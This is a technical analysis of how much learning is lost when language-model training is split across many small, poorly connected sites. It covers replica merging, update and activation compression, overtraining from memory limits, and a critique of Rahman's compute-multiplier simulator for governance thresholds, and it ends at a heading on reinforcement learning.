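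Belilovsky and colleagues compared several inner optimisers on up to 96 replicas. SOAP and SPlus, which did best, use statistics from earlier steps to spread the noise in their updates more evenly. With AdamW, the noise from small batches is concentrated in directions where the loss is very sensitive. With 64 replicas, the loss curved 460 to 730 times as sharply in a particularly noisy direction as in a random one for AdamW, compared with 1.5 times for SPlus.

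The losses for a model with 512 million parameters and H = 30 were:

| Inner optimiser | Data parallelism | 8 replicas | 96 replicas | Increase at 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.958 | 12% |
| Muon (MuLoCo) | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.787 | 8% |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.676 | 4% |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.663 | 2% |

The last column compares each optimiser with itself, which makes the loss from splitting look smaller than it is. SPlus loses only 2%, for a multiplier of about 1.5, but a developer with one large site would choose SOAP, which reaches 2.563 there. The best result on 96 replicas is 3.9% worse than that, for a multiplier of about 2.2. The same caution applies to IsoLoCo, because it beats ordinary data parallelism by 1.4% when it runs on a single replica.

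A multiplier of 2.2 on 96 replicas is still far better than standard DiLoCo achieves. Estimates of what a determined developer could do in 2026 should assume these methods rather than rely on the 2025 formulas based on AdamW. However, SOAP and SPlus need more memory than Muon, which is a drawback for small sites, and the comparisons only cover models with up to 512 million parameters.

The amount of learning lost also depends on tuning. With small batches, AdamW works better if it averages the size of past gradients over more steps. With 64 replicas, changing only that setting lowered the loss from 2.884 to 2.849, about as much as using 1.3 times the compute would.

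### Compressed and delayed updates

Compressing updates can also reduce what the model learns, depending on what happens to the discarded information. Horoi and colleagues tested two methods that permanently drop some entries from each replica's update. Dropping a tenth of the entries raised the loss only from 2.990 to between 2.993 and 2.997, but the results worsened steadily as the methods dropped more.

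*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced SparseLoCo, which uses error feedback instead. SparseLoCo divides each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers, sends only the largest entries in each block, and reduces each of those to 2 bits. Each replica adds 95% of what this leaves out to its next update. *Covenant-72B* (2026), a report on a model trained with SparseLoCo over the internet, states that the method outperforms DiLoCo despite sending much less data.

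That claim is plausible, but the main experiments tested it narrowly, with a 512-million-parameter model, eight replicas and only 15 steps between merges. Still, they suggest that 2-bit updates need not cause the severe damage seen in Google's Decoupled DiLoCo tests, where the loss rose by 32%. If the developer can use error feedback, an estimate should not include a separate penalty for compression, but it also should not rely on these results holding for hundreds of replicas.

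Overlapping the exchange with computation also impairs learning, because replicas then train with incomplete or outdated information. *LACCO* compares several ways of doing this with 16 replicas. Standard DiLoCo, which waits for each exchange, reached a loss of 3.143. Eager DiLoCo, in which each replica uses its own latest update until the average arrives, reached 3.445, which is 9.6% higher and equivalent to needing about seven times as much compute. The paper's own method came within 0.4% of standard DiLoCo. With two replicas, Eager DiLoCo was almost as good as the standard version, since each replica's own update makes up half of the average. An estimate that assumes complete overlap therefore needs the loss measured for that method and a similar number of replicas.

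### Loss and abilities

All these multipliers are based on the assumption that two models with the same loss are equally capable. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, question this. They trained nanochat, a small open-source chatbot with about 550 million parameters, once with data parallelism and once with DiLoCo on eight replicas and H = 100. After pretraining, the DiLoCo model scored 0.179 on a combined benchmark, and the data-parallel model scored 0.207.

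The difference grew after Acker and colleagues trained both models to answer questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the ordinary model got 33% right and the DiLoCo model got 25%, no better than guessing. Switching to data parallelism after pretraining did not help. They suspect that training the replicas apart damaged the model's internal representations in a way later training could not repair.

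A simpler explanation is that the DiLoCo model was much worse to begin with. Its loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher, while Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 at the same size and number of replicas. The longer interval can explain only a little of this, since Horoi and colleagues found that going from H = 30 to H = 120 added 0.026. Acker and colleagues took their settings from earlier work and did not tune them for nanochat, which uses Muon as well as AdamW. To show that DiLoCo harms abilities beyond its effect on the loss, they would have needed a third model, trained with data parallelism and stopped when its loss matched the DiLoCo model's.

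Larger experiments showed no such collapse. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, trained on eight groups of chips, matched the benchmark scores of models trained with data parallelism. Two mixture-of-experts models also performed comparably. Benchmark scores are too coarse to reveal a loss gap of 1%, so these results are compatible with a multiplier of 1.2 or 1.3. But they make it unlikely that a well-tuned run on eight sites produces a model much weaker than its loss suggests.

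## Losses from limited memory: models that are too small or split across sites

If each replica has to fit into the memory of one site, adding sites lets the developer process more text in the same time but not train a larger model. In 740 days, seven of Rahman's sites with 16 GH200s each could train a 160-billion-parameter model on about 6 trillion tokens, and 34 could train a model of the same size on about 29 trillion. With 34 sites, a larger model trained on less text would be better.

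### What fills the memory

Training usually needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter and 8 for two running averages of past gradients. Rahman's model sizes imply 16 bytes per parameter on A100s and about 14 on chips that train with 8-bit numbers. At 14.4 bytes each, 160 billion parameters fill all 2,304 GB of a GH200 site, leaving no room for intermediate results.

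Twelve of the 16 bytes per parameter don't have to be on the AI chips. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes a system from the startup Pluralis in which each machine keeps the precise copy and the running averages in its ordinary memory, updates the parameters on its main processor, and copies the result back to the chip. With only 4 bytes per parameter left on the chips, a GH200 site could in principle hold over 500 billion parameters. The copying happens once per training step, which adds little time when a step takes about 50 seconds, as it did in Pluralis's run. But each machine in that run held only about a billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. The calculations below keep the limit at 160 billion parameters, which may be too strict.

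### From a small model to a compute penalty

The Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, can turn a badly proportioned model into a loss of compute. The published parameters are not good enough for this. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The resulting formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla itself on 20. Besiroglu's team recovered the data from a plot, reading each loss from the colour of its point, and refitted the formula to 240 runs:

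L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The last two terms together are the reducible loss. For a fixed amount of compute, making the model 1% larger means training on about 1% less text. The parameter term then falls by α% and the data term rises by β%. The best size is where these changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At that point the parameter term makes up β/(α + β), or 51%, of the reducible loss, and the data term makes up 49%. A model with k times the best number of parameters gets 1/k times the best number of tokens, so its reducible loss, relative to the best one, is

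R/R* = 0.51 × k^(−0.348) + 0.49 × k^0.366

The best reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), or −0.178. Since 1/0.178 is 5.6, an optimal run could reach the same loss as this one with a fraction (R/R*)^(−5.6) of the compute.

A model with 160 billion parameters trained on 29 trillion tokens has a reducible loss of 0.086, with 0.061 from the parameter term and 0.025 from the data term. The best model for the same compute has about 527 billion parameters, trains on 8.8 trillion tokens, and has a reducible loss of 0.079. The smaller model is therefore 0.30 times the optimal size (k), and its reducible loss is 1.09 times the optimum (R/R*). A compute-optimal run would reach the same loss with 61% of the compute. Rahman's simulator gives 62.5% for this share.

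The two calculations differ on how overtrained the model is. It is trained on 181 tokens per parameter. Rahman calls this seven times the optimum, which implies an optimum of about 26. In the refitted formula, the best model for this compute is trained on 17 tokens per parameter, so 181 is 11 times the optimum.

The formula also implies a limit on what adding sites can achieve. Unlimited text would remove the data term, but the parameter term would stay at 0.061. A well-proportioned centralised run reaches that reducible loss with about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so no number of these sites could train a better model than that run, even if splitting the work lost no efficiency. For the 80 billion parameters that 16 H100s can hold, the equivalent centralised run takes about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

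### How much depends on the fit

The 61% figure depends on a difference of 0.007 in a total loss of about 1.90. Besiroglu and colleagues could read individual losses from the plot only to within about 0.01. Fitting 240 runs averages out much of that error, but the example also extrapolates far beyond the largest of those models, which had about 16 billion parameters.

Other fits to the Chinchilla data give very different answers. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits the formula to 217 runs below 10²¹ FLOP and gets a data exponent of 0.44 to 0.46, depending on how the procedure weights errors. With a higher exponent, extra text stops helping sooner, so overtraining wastes more compute. The table applies each fit to the example.

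| Fit | Best tokens per parameter at this compute | Share of its compute the run is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 83 | 95% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 17 | 61% |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 4 to 5 | 27% to 32% |

The first row comes from the faulty fit, and its optimum of 4 to 5 tokens per parameter is far below what developers have found in larger experiments. The middle row is the most believable, but the plausible range for this penalty is wide. Rahman also warns that the error could go in either direction.

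### Overtraining on purpose

The calculation so far does not include what a developer saves by running a smaller model after training. According to Rahman, the compute used to run a model over its lifetime is generally within a factor of ten of its training compute.

In the example, a centralised developer could match the quality of the 160-billion-parameter model by training a 410-billion-parameter model with 61% of the compute. But after training, the larger model needs 820 billion operations for each token it reads or writes, compared with 320 billion for the smaller one. After about 22 trillion tokens, the two models would have used the same total compute for training and use. By then, running the larger model would have taken about as much compute as training it.

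The table extends this comparison to other degrees of overtraining. The last column shows how much use it takes, as a multiple of the larger model's training compute, before the smaller model requires less compute overall.

| Overtraining factor | Share of its compute the run is worth | Use needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 84% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 63% | 1.0 |
| 25 | 42% | 2.0 |
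| 50 | 29% | 3.4 |
| 100 | 18% | 5.8 |

At a factor of 2 or 4, most developers would choose the small model anyway, so an estimate shouldn't count that choice as a loss. At a factor of 50, the choice would make sense only for a very heavily used model. A developer who needs the model for a few specialised tasks saves little on running costs, so they bear nearly the full penalty.

### Running out of text

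A small model also needs far more text. The best-proportioned model in the example would need 8.8 trillion tokens, while the smaller, overtrained one would need 29 trillion. That is almost twice the size of FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens filtered from 96 snapshots of the web.

The developer could train on the same text repeatedly, but the model learns less from each repetition, and the Chinchilla formula does not include this effect. In the worst case, the model would learn nothing from the second pass over FineWeb, so the data term would stay at its value for 15 trillion tokens and the run would be worth 40% of its compute instead of 61%. The real figure should lie between these two, because repeated text still has some value.

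The data shortage grows with the number of sites. Rahman assumes that developers have enough fresh text and estimates that they need at most tens of trillions of tokens. That is too low for the largest configuration, whose 4,706 sites would need about 235 trillion tokens to perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations on a model with 180 billion parameters. A well-proportioned model would need about 26 trillion for the same compute. Estimates for thousands of small sites are therefore too favourable unless they include a penalty for repeated data.

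### Splitting one model across sites

A developer can avoid overtraining by spreading each replica over several sites. Pipeline parallelism suits this best because each site needs to communicate only with its neighbours. Each site sends its activations (the intermediate results for each token) to the next site in the forward pass, and receives gradients of the same size from that site in the backward pass.

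This traffic can't be delayed for hundreds of steps, as the merging of replicas can, because the next site can't start work on a token until its activations arrive. Suppose a model with 160 billion parameters, 88 layers and a width of 12,288 is split between two sites, each with 16 H100s. Each token's activations are then 12,288 numbers. At 40% utilisation, each site can process about 13,200 tokens per second, so at 16 bits per number the link must carry 2.6 Gbit/s in each direction. With a 100 Mbit/s connection, the chips would work less than 4% of the time.

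The usual idle time at the start and end of each step matters much less here. If the sites process a million tokens per step in windows of 4,096, the pipeline formula gives an idle share of 0.4%. Because of latency, the developer must keep several windows in transit so that each site has other work to do while it waits.

### Why wider models are easier to split

Ryabinin and colleagues developed this approach in 2023 for unreliable machines with slow connections and named it SWARM. Epoch AI describes the square-cube law behind it, by which traffic grows in proportion to a model's width but computation grows with the square of the width.

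The reason is that a block of l layers with width d has about 12 × l × d² parameters. The forward pass takes two operations per parameter, or 24 × l × d² per token, and then the site sends d numbers. For each number it sends, it therefore performs

24 × l × d operations

Doubling the width doubles the time available to send each number. In the example above, a site with 44 layers performs 13 million operations for each number it sends. A machine with four layers of width 5,120, as in Pluralis's run, performs about half a million.

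The name "square-cube" fits if the number of tokens grows with the width, because multiplying two n × n matrices takes on the order of n³ operations but involves only n² numbers. Avraham and colleagues point out that developers also add layers as they widen a model. If the number of sites per replica stays the same, the ratio of computation to traffic then grows with the square of the width. If the developer adds sites to hold the extra layers, each token crosses more links, which cancels part of the gain. Faster chips also reduce the gain, because they need faster links.

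### Compressing activations

Activations are harder to compress than the updates that replicas exchange, because an error in one site's activations affects every later layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) shows that such errors can grow exponentially with depth. In the paper's tests, models did not train successfully when any of the usual methods (sparsification, quantisation or low-rank approximation) was set to shrink activations a hundredfold.

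Ramasinghe and colleagues' own method, which Pluralis first presented as Protocol Models, restricts the model instead. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. The method confines all these outputs to the same 40 directions, out of 4,096 in their main experiments. A machine subtracts a fixed part of the total, which the next machine can look up, and sends the rest as 40 numbers per token. The next machine reconstructs the total exactly, so no error builds up.

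They tested the method on a model with 8 billion parameters, using 64 small data-centre chips in four regions joined by links of 60 to 350 Mbit/s. Training was as fast as in a single region with links of at least 16 Gbit/s. Without compression, the same distributed setup was 13 times slower. In the two-site example, a hundredfold reduction would cut the traffic from 2.6 Gbit/s to 26 Mbit/s, well within the capacity of a 100 Mbit/s connection.

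"Lossless" describes only the transmission, and a model that can write in only 40 directions might still learn less than an unrestricted one. Ramasinghe and colleagues found no such loss in a 640-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens. Its perplexity was 12.53, compared with 12.61 for the ordinary model. This is encouraging, but their model was about 250 times smaller than the one in the example.

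### A full training run with a split model

Pluralis used the method for a much longer run in May and June 2026. The model, Pluralis-8B, has 8.6 billion parameters split into seven stages, and 330 machines from outside contributors helped train it on 500 billion tokens. For each unit of peak computing speed, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a centralised run on H100s.

Much of the shortfall came from chips waiting. Avraham and colleagues report utilisation of 36% to 39% in the first and last stages, which ran only on Pluralis's own well-connected machines, and 19% to 22% in the five middle stages, where the contributors' machines were. A typical machine in the middle stages computed for 276 milliseconds per portion of text and waited for 139 milliseconds. Without compression, sending one 4,096-token window at 200 Mbit/s would have taken over three seconds.

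Some of the idleness was deliberate, because Pluralis put extra machines in the middle stages to cover for those that left. Bandwidth above the 200 Mbit/s entry requirement made no difference to a machine's output. Machines with the longest delays processed about 40% less than those with the shortest, though they also tended to have slower chips.

Splitting a model into stages and also replicating those stages creates another problem. Pluralis's machines save memory by recalculating their intermediate results in the backward pass. If a different replica of the same stage does the recalculation, the gradient no longer matches the forward pass, because that replica's parameters are slightly different. In a test with a billion-parameter model, this mismatch raised the loss by about 0.4 after 8,000 steps. Pluralis therefore sent each portion of text back through the same machines that had handled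 it in the forward pass.

The final loss of Pluralis-8B closely matched that of a centralised reference run, which suggests that unreliable machines did little harm. Both runs had the same restriction on their layers, so the comparison gives little information about how much compression raised the loss. To measure that effect at this scale, Pluralis would also have needed an unrestricted model.

### When splitting pays

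In the example with 34 GH200 sites, a group of four could hold the best-proportioned model of 527 billion parameters. The developer would have eight replicas instead of 34, with two sites left over. Splitting the model this way removes the overtraining penalty. Considering only that benefit, splitting is worthwhile if it preserves more than 61% of the run's speed and learning combined.

At Pluralis's 63%, the two options would be almost equal. Rahman's cautious setting for activation compression would make splitting the worse option. That setting leaves 56% of the compute after eight stages, a loss of about 8% at each boundary. Three boundaries would leave 78%, which would reduce the 63% to 49%. However, permanent sites with identical chips should spend less time waiting than machines that come and go, and merging eight replicas loses less than merging 34.

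Splitting models across sites becomes more worthwhile as the number of sites grows. In Rahman's search for the cheapest hardware at 100 Mbit/s, splitting models over pairs of sites first becomes the cheapest option at 2,880 sites. The search is for a given centralised-equivalent compute and doesn't account for overtraining, so splitting might be worthwhile with fewer sites.

### Sparse models

The memory limit applies to all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, not only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them per token, so it needs much less computation than a dense model of the same total size but about as much memory.

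If every site holds a full replica, making the model sparse does not raise the memory limit. A GH200 site can store 160 billion parameters whether the model is dense or sparse. With DeepSeek-V3's proportions, a sparse model of that size would use only about 9 billion parameters per token. The sites could then process 18 times as much text, but they already have more computing capacity than they can use well on such a small model, and fresh text is running short.

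Sparse models help only if different sites hold different experts. Epoch AI mentions two such designs, Learning@home (2020) and SPES (2025), but gives no measurements of their speed or quality. In principle, nine sites with 16 H100s each have enough combined memory for DeepSeek-V3.

If tokens have to travel to experts at other sites, the links between sites can limit training speed. In a model with 60 sparse layers, a token's activations could leave the site and return at each layer, crossing the links up to 120 times in the forward pass, compared with once in a two-site pipeline. A pipeline is therefore the better-supported assumption for a model that doesn't fit on one site and is trained over ordinary internet connections.

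## Combining the separate losses into one estimate

A developer who splits a training run over many small sites loses learning in several ways at once. The replicas drift apart, compression makes their updates less accurate, and limited memory keeps the model too small. Rahman's simulator is the fullest published attempt to combine these losses into one number. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists the paper describing it among six by MIRI staff at a 2026 workshop on AI governance research.

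### How the model works

Rahman starts from the operations that the chips perform for the training and discounts them twice:

centralised-equivalent compute = operations performed × η

quality-adjusted compute = centralised-equivalent compute × χ

The efficiency, η, covers what the run loses because the sites train apart. The overtraining factor, χ, covers the loss from a model that is too small for the amount of text. Efficiency is itself a product of up to four factors:

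η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

| Factor | Source of the loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| η_H | Many steps between merges | 1 − α × log₁₀ H, usually 0.90 to 0.98 |
| η_comp | Compressed updates | 0.99 at 150-fold compression |
| η_rep | Merging many replicas | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| η_act | Compressed activations, if several sites share a replica | 0.56 for eight stages in a cautious setting |
| χ | Overtraining | 0.21 to 0.98 |

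The coefficient α falls as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, it is about 0.05, so with 50 steps between merges, η_H = 1 − 0.05 × 1.7 ≈ 0.91. Rahman fitted η_H to the original DiLoCo paper, the experiments of Charles and colleagues, and Stich's earlier work on local SGD, a simpler method of the same kind. The replica factor comes only from the experiments of Charles and colleagues, and the overtraining factor comes from the Chinchilla formula.

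The compression factor comes from *Covenant-72B*. Each site in that run sent 64 of every 4,096 numbers in an update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This takes 896 bits, compared with 131,072 for sending all 4,096 as 32-bit numbers, a 146-fold reduction. The 150-fold figure therefore applies only when the starting volume is calculated at 32 bits per number, and the reduction from 16-bit updates is 73-fold.

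The evidence that this compression reduces effective compute by just 1% is weak. Rahman points out that the model matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, with far fewer training tokens. But the two models differed in their data, tokenisers and training recipes, and *Covenant-72B* calls such comparisons "not fully controlled". Rahman assumes elsewhere that training methods become three times as efficient every year, and at that rate, progress since 2023 could easily hide a much larger reduction. The small experiments in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* are better evidence. In them, sparse updates with error feedback gave a lower loss than DiLoCo's full updates at all four intervals tested, from 15 to 100 steps. This supports a factor close to 1, at least for small models and few replicas.

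The activation factor is more uncertain. Rahman reports that cautious values reduce the quality-adjusted compute of about 2,000 sites by 49% compared with the best guess. Lowering η_act from 1 to 0.56 would explain a reduction of at most 44%. The simulator's cautious setting applies to compression in general, so it may lower η_comp as well.

### Results by size of run

The table gives Rahman's results for runs of about two years over 100 Mbit/s connections. The targets are amounts of centralised-equivalent compute. The last column is 1/(η × χ), the number of operations the split run performs for each operation a well-proportioned centralised run would need.

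| Target | Replicas | H | Efficiency (η) | Overtraining factor (χ) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 18 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴) | 7 | 19 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.7 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 19 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10²⁵) | about 620 | 19 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 20 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2,353 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 12 |

The row with 34 replicas shows how the factors combine. With α at about 0.05, 19 steps between merges give an η_H of 0.94. Compression reduces efficiency by another 1%, so a total efficiency of 0.37 implies a replica factor of about 0.40. Multiplying that total by the overtraining factor of 0.63 gives 0.23, and 1/0.23 is 4.3.

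Merging replicas causes the largest loss in the first two rows, where overtraining hardly matters. The loss from overtraining then grows quickly, because adding sites lets the run process more text but not hold a larger model. By the last row, overtraining wastes more compute than all the losses in η combined.

### Chips that wait

The last row of the table looks odd because its efficiency is more than twice that of the row above, even though it has almost four times as many replicas.

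Part of the explanation is that η, like the compute multiplier, leaves out the time chips spend waiting. In the first four rows, the chips reach about 40% of their peak speed, as they would at one large site. In the last row they reach less than 3%, so each operation takes 15 times as long, and the penalty in chip time (m × U₀/U) is 12 × 15 = 180. The penalties for the five rows are therefore 1.3, 1.7, 4.3, 20 and 180, without the odd drop at the end.

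The waiting also helps to explain the high efficiency. Sites that merge every three steps drift apart very little, so they learn more per operation, but their chips sit idle most of the time while the sites exchange data. Someone who took the efficiency of 0.39 from the table and assumed a normal utilisation of 40% would underestimate the hardware needed by a factor of 15.

Slow links can reduce η even when no chips wait. In Rahman's results for a target of 10²⁵ FLOP, the replicas merge every 61 steps at 30 Mbit/s, every 19 at 100 Mbit/s, every 7 at 300 Mbit/s and every 2 at 1 Gbit/s. The interval in steps times the bandwidth in Mbit/s is always about 2,000, which suggests that the simulator uses the shortest interval at which the exchange still fits into the computing time. Over the same range, efficiency rises from 0.15 to 0.82, although the number of replicas changes too. An estimate that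 takes η from one scenario and the bandwidth from another will therefore be wrong.

### Three estimates of the replica penalty

Two simpler rules estimate the efficiency lost by merging replicas. Charles and colleagues give a joint formula, and Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.5 for every eightfold increase in replicas. The table compares both with 1/η, the multiplier implied by Rahman's efficiency η, leaving out overtraining.

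| Replicas | Rahman | Joint formula | Epoch AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 34 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| about 620 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The three estimates are close for small numbers of replicas. Without the interval and compression factors, Rahman's figures for 2 and 7 replicas are almost identical to those of the joint formula. But this agreement isn't independent confirmation, because all three estimates come from the same experiments, in which Charles and colleagues trained models on up to eight replicas.

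Beyond eight replicas, the rules differ because they extend the same few points in different ways. The penalty grows with the number of replicas to the power of 0.24 in the joint formula, 0.19 in Epoch AI's rule, and about 0.30 in Rahman's results at H = 19 between 7 and 620 replicas. These exponents are hard to distinguish with data from eight replicas, but at 620 replicas the choice among them can nearly double the penalty.

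Other measurements suggest that Rahman overestimates the penalty for small numbers of replicas. With eight replicas and 2.4 billion parameters, the measured loss gap corresponds to a multiplier of 1.25, or about 1.4 if part of the loss is irreducible. Rahman's multiplier is 1.7 for seven replicas of a model with 160 billion parameters, even though the paper describes the penalty as shrinking as models get larger.

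With many replicas, the joint formula may instead underestimate the penalty. Horoi and colleagues measured a gap equivalent to a multiplier of about 6 with 64 replicas of a 512-million-parameter model, where the formula gives 2.7. Rahman's model reaches 6 only at several hundred replicas. Larger models and newer optimisers should lower the penalty, but no experiment shows by how much at hundreds of replicas.

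### A hidden dependence on the interval

Rahman describes the loss from long intervals as small, between 2% and 10% of the compute. The published results depend much more strongly on the interval. With 34 replicas and 160 billion parameters, going from 19 to 20 steps between merges lowers the efficiency by 1.6%, from 0.3698 to 0.3639. The formula for η_H accounts for a drop of only about 0.1%.

Two results for a 91-billion-parameter model show the same thing on a larger scale. Two replicas that merge every 18 steps have an efficiency of 0.80, while 16 replicas that merge every 2 steps have an efficiency of 0.82. By the joint formula, eight times as many replicas should need about 1.6 times as much compute, so the replica factor must also depend on H. The paper doesn't give a formula for this factor and refers readers to the simulator's documentation.

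Some dependence makes sense, because replicas have less time to drift when they merge often. But the experiments don't support such a large benefit from very short intervals. Rahman assumes that merging at every step carries no penalty, since the run would then be ordinary data parallelism. This is true of the simplest optimisers but not of DiLoCo with AdamW, for which Charles and colleagues got their worst results when merging at every step. The next shortest interval they tested was 5 steps.

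Experiments by Belilovsky and colleagues with 64 replicas of a small model support the same conclusion. Their losses correspond to a multiplier of nearly 10 when the replicas merge every 30 steps and about 7 even when they merge at every step, though the comparison is rough.

This matters most for the run with 2,353 replicas, which merges every three steps. If its penalty followed the trend of the results at H = 19, its efficiency would be about 0.10 instead of 0.39, and its quality-adjusted compute would fall from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The true figure could lie between these values or outside them, since nobody has trained thousands of replicas this way.

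### Whether the losses multiply

Multiplying the factors assumes that each loss takes the same share of the compute regardless of the size of the others. One problem is that including a separate η_H double-counts some of the harm from the interval between merges. Charles and colleagues merged their replicas every 30 steps in the experiments behind the joint formula, so the replica penalty they measured already includes the harm from a 30-step interval. The error is at most about 10%, which is small next to the other uncertainties.

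How efficiency combines with overtraining matters more. In the example with 34 replicas, the sites train a 160-billion-parameter model on about 29 trillion tokens with an efficiency of 0.37. By the definition of centralised-equivalent compute, the result is as good as a model of the same size trained at one large site on 37% as many tokens, or 11 trillion. Rahman calculates the overtraining factor from all 29 trillion tokens, which is seven times the optimum, but the equivalent centralised model is overtrained by a factor of only 2.6.

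With the Chinchilla formula as refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, the overtraining factor for 11 trillion tokens is about 0.85 instead of 0.62, which lowers the compute multiplier from 4.3 to 3.2. If splitting a run wastes text, the waste does less harm to a model that has more text than it can use well.

Splitting might instead add a fixed amount to the loss, however much text the model is trained on. This would fit what Charles and colleagues found, that overtraining hardly changed the gap between DiLoCo and data parallelism. The table applies all three assumptions to the larger runs and uses the same formula for the last two columns.

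| Target | Losses multiply | Splitting adds a fixed amount to the loss | Splitting wastes text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 | 10 | 7 |

Multiplication gives the highest penalty in every row. It may overstate the penalty by a factor of about two for heavily overtrained models. The overtraining tests by Charles and colleagues stopped at four replicas, so they don't show which assumption is right for hundreds of replicas.

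### Extrapolation and the author's caveats

Rahman acknowledges that the model extrapolates far beyond its evidence. The main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, but the results apply them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to up to 250 times as many replicas. The largest DiLoCo-type run that Rahman found was *Covenant-72B*, which used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and averaged about 17 replicas. The run with 2,353 replicas uses more than 500 times as many FLOP.

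Rahman thinks several choices make the estimates too pessimistic. The model usually assumes that methods work worse beyond the scale at which researchers have tested them, and it leaves out future improvements. Its original compression setting was 16-fold, but *Covenant-72B* achieved nine times that. The overtraining factor also penalises the modest overtraining that many developers would choose anyway.

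Other choices favour the constrained developer:

- The developer never runs short of fresh text, although the largest runs need more than any public dataset contains.
- The developer is willing to train for two years, even if a long run carries other risks.
- All sites finish their work at the same moment, and none drops out. Rahman expects existing methods for slow or missing sites to keep this effect small.

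The overtraining factor could be wrong in either direction, because it relies on extrapolating the Chinchilla formula to much larger runs.

These caveats apply to different parts of the range and don't cancel out. The pessimistic replica penalty matters most for runs with a few sites, while the assumption of unlimited text matters most for runs with thousands. Rahman considers it a robust finding that split runs can pass the compute thresholds, but concludes that the exact values are very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

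The uncertainty is already considerable at 34 replicas. A replica penalty of 2.0, from Epoch AI's rule, and an overtraining factor of 0.95, from the original Chinchilla fit, give a multiplier of 2.1. The penalty of 4.0 that Horoi and colleagues measured for 32 replicas and an overtraining factor of 0.27, the lowest from later fits, give a multiplier of 15. Neither extreme is likely, because the low one uses a fit with a known fault and the high one uses measurements on a model with 178 million parameters. A range of 3 to 6 around Rahman's 4.3 is a reasonable judgement, not a statistical interval.

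The same exercise gives a much narrower range for two replicas. The loss from overtraining is almost zero, and direct measurements exist for two replicas, though not for a model of this size. In those measurements, two replicas did as well as one or slightly worse, so the multiplier of 1.3 is more likely to be too high than too low.

### Comparison with frontier models

Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models", and MIRI describes them as "frontier-level". This is plausible if the measure is centralised-equivalent compute, since the largest run in the table reaches 10²⁶ FLOP and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which Rahman cites, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

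But centralised-equivalent compute doesn't correct for the small size of the model, which in this run is overtrained by a factor of 51. After that correction, the figure is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the highest in Rahman's results. It equals the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and is less than a third of the estimate for GPT-5. If splitting only wastes text, the corrected figure rises to about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is roughly what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B and a little over half of the estimate for GPT-5.

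Rahman calls the correction excessively pessimistic for modest overtraining, but a factor of 51 is not modest. Adding sites doesn't help much either. Increasing the number of replicas from 34 to 2,353 multiplies the operations performed by more than nine but raises the quality-adjusted compute by a factor of only 3.3.

A model trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would be much better than GPT-4, because training methods have improved since 2023. But frontier developers also have access to better methods, and they use more compute. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models had used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest runs on volunteer networks, which would be up to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 16 to 29 times the corrected figures for Rahman's largest run. In the same article, Epoch AI reports that frontier training compute grows fivefold each year, and at that rate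 the gap equals about two years.

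## Adjusting the estimate for reinforcement learning

The multipliers above apply to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Much of the work is generating attempts, which sites can do without exchanging gradients. Applying a pretraining multiplier to a whole frontier model therefore overstates the penalty, by an amount that depends mainly on the share of compute used for reinforcement learning.

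### The share of reinforcement learning

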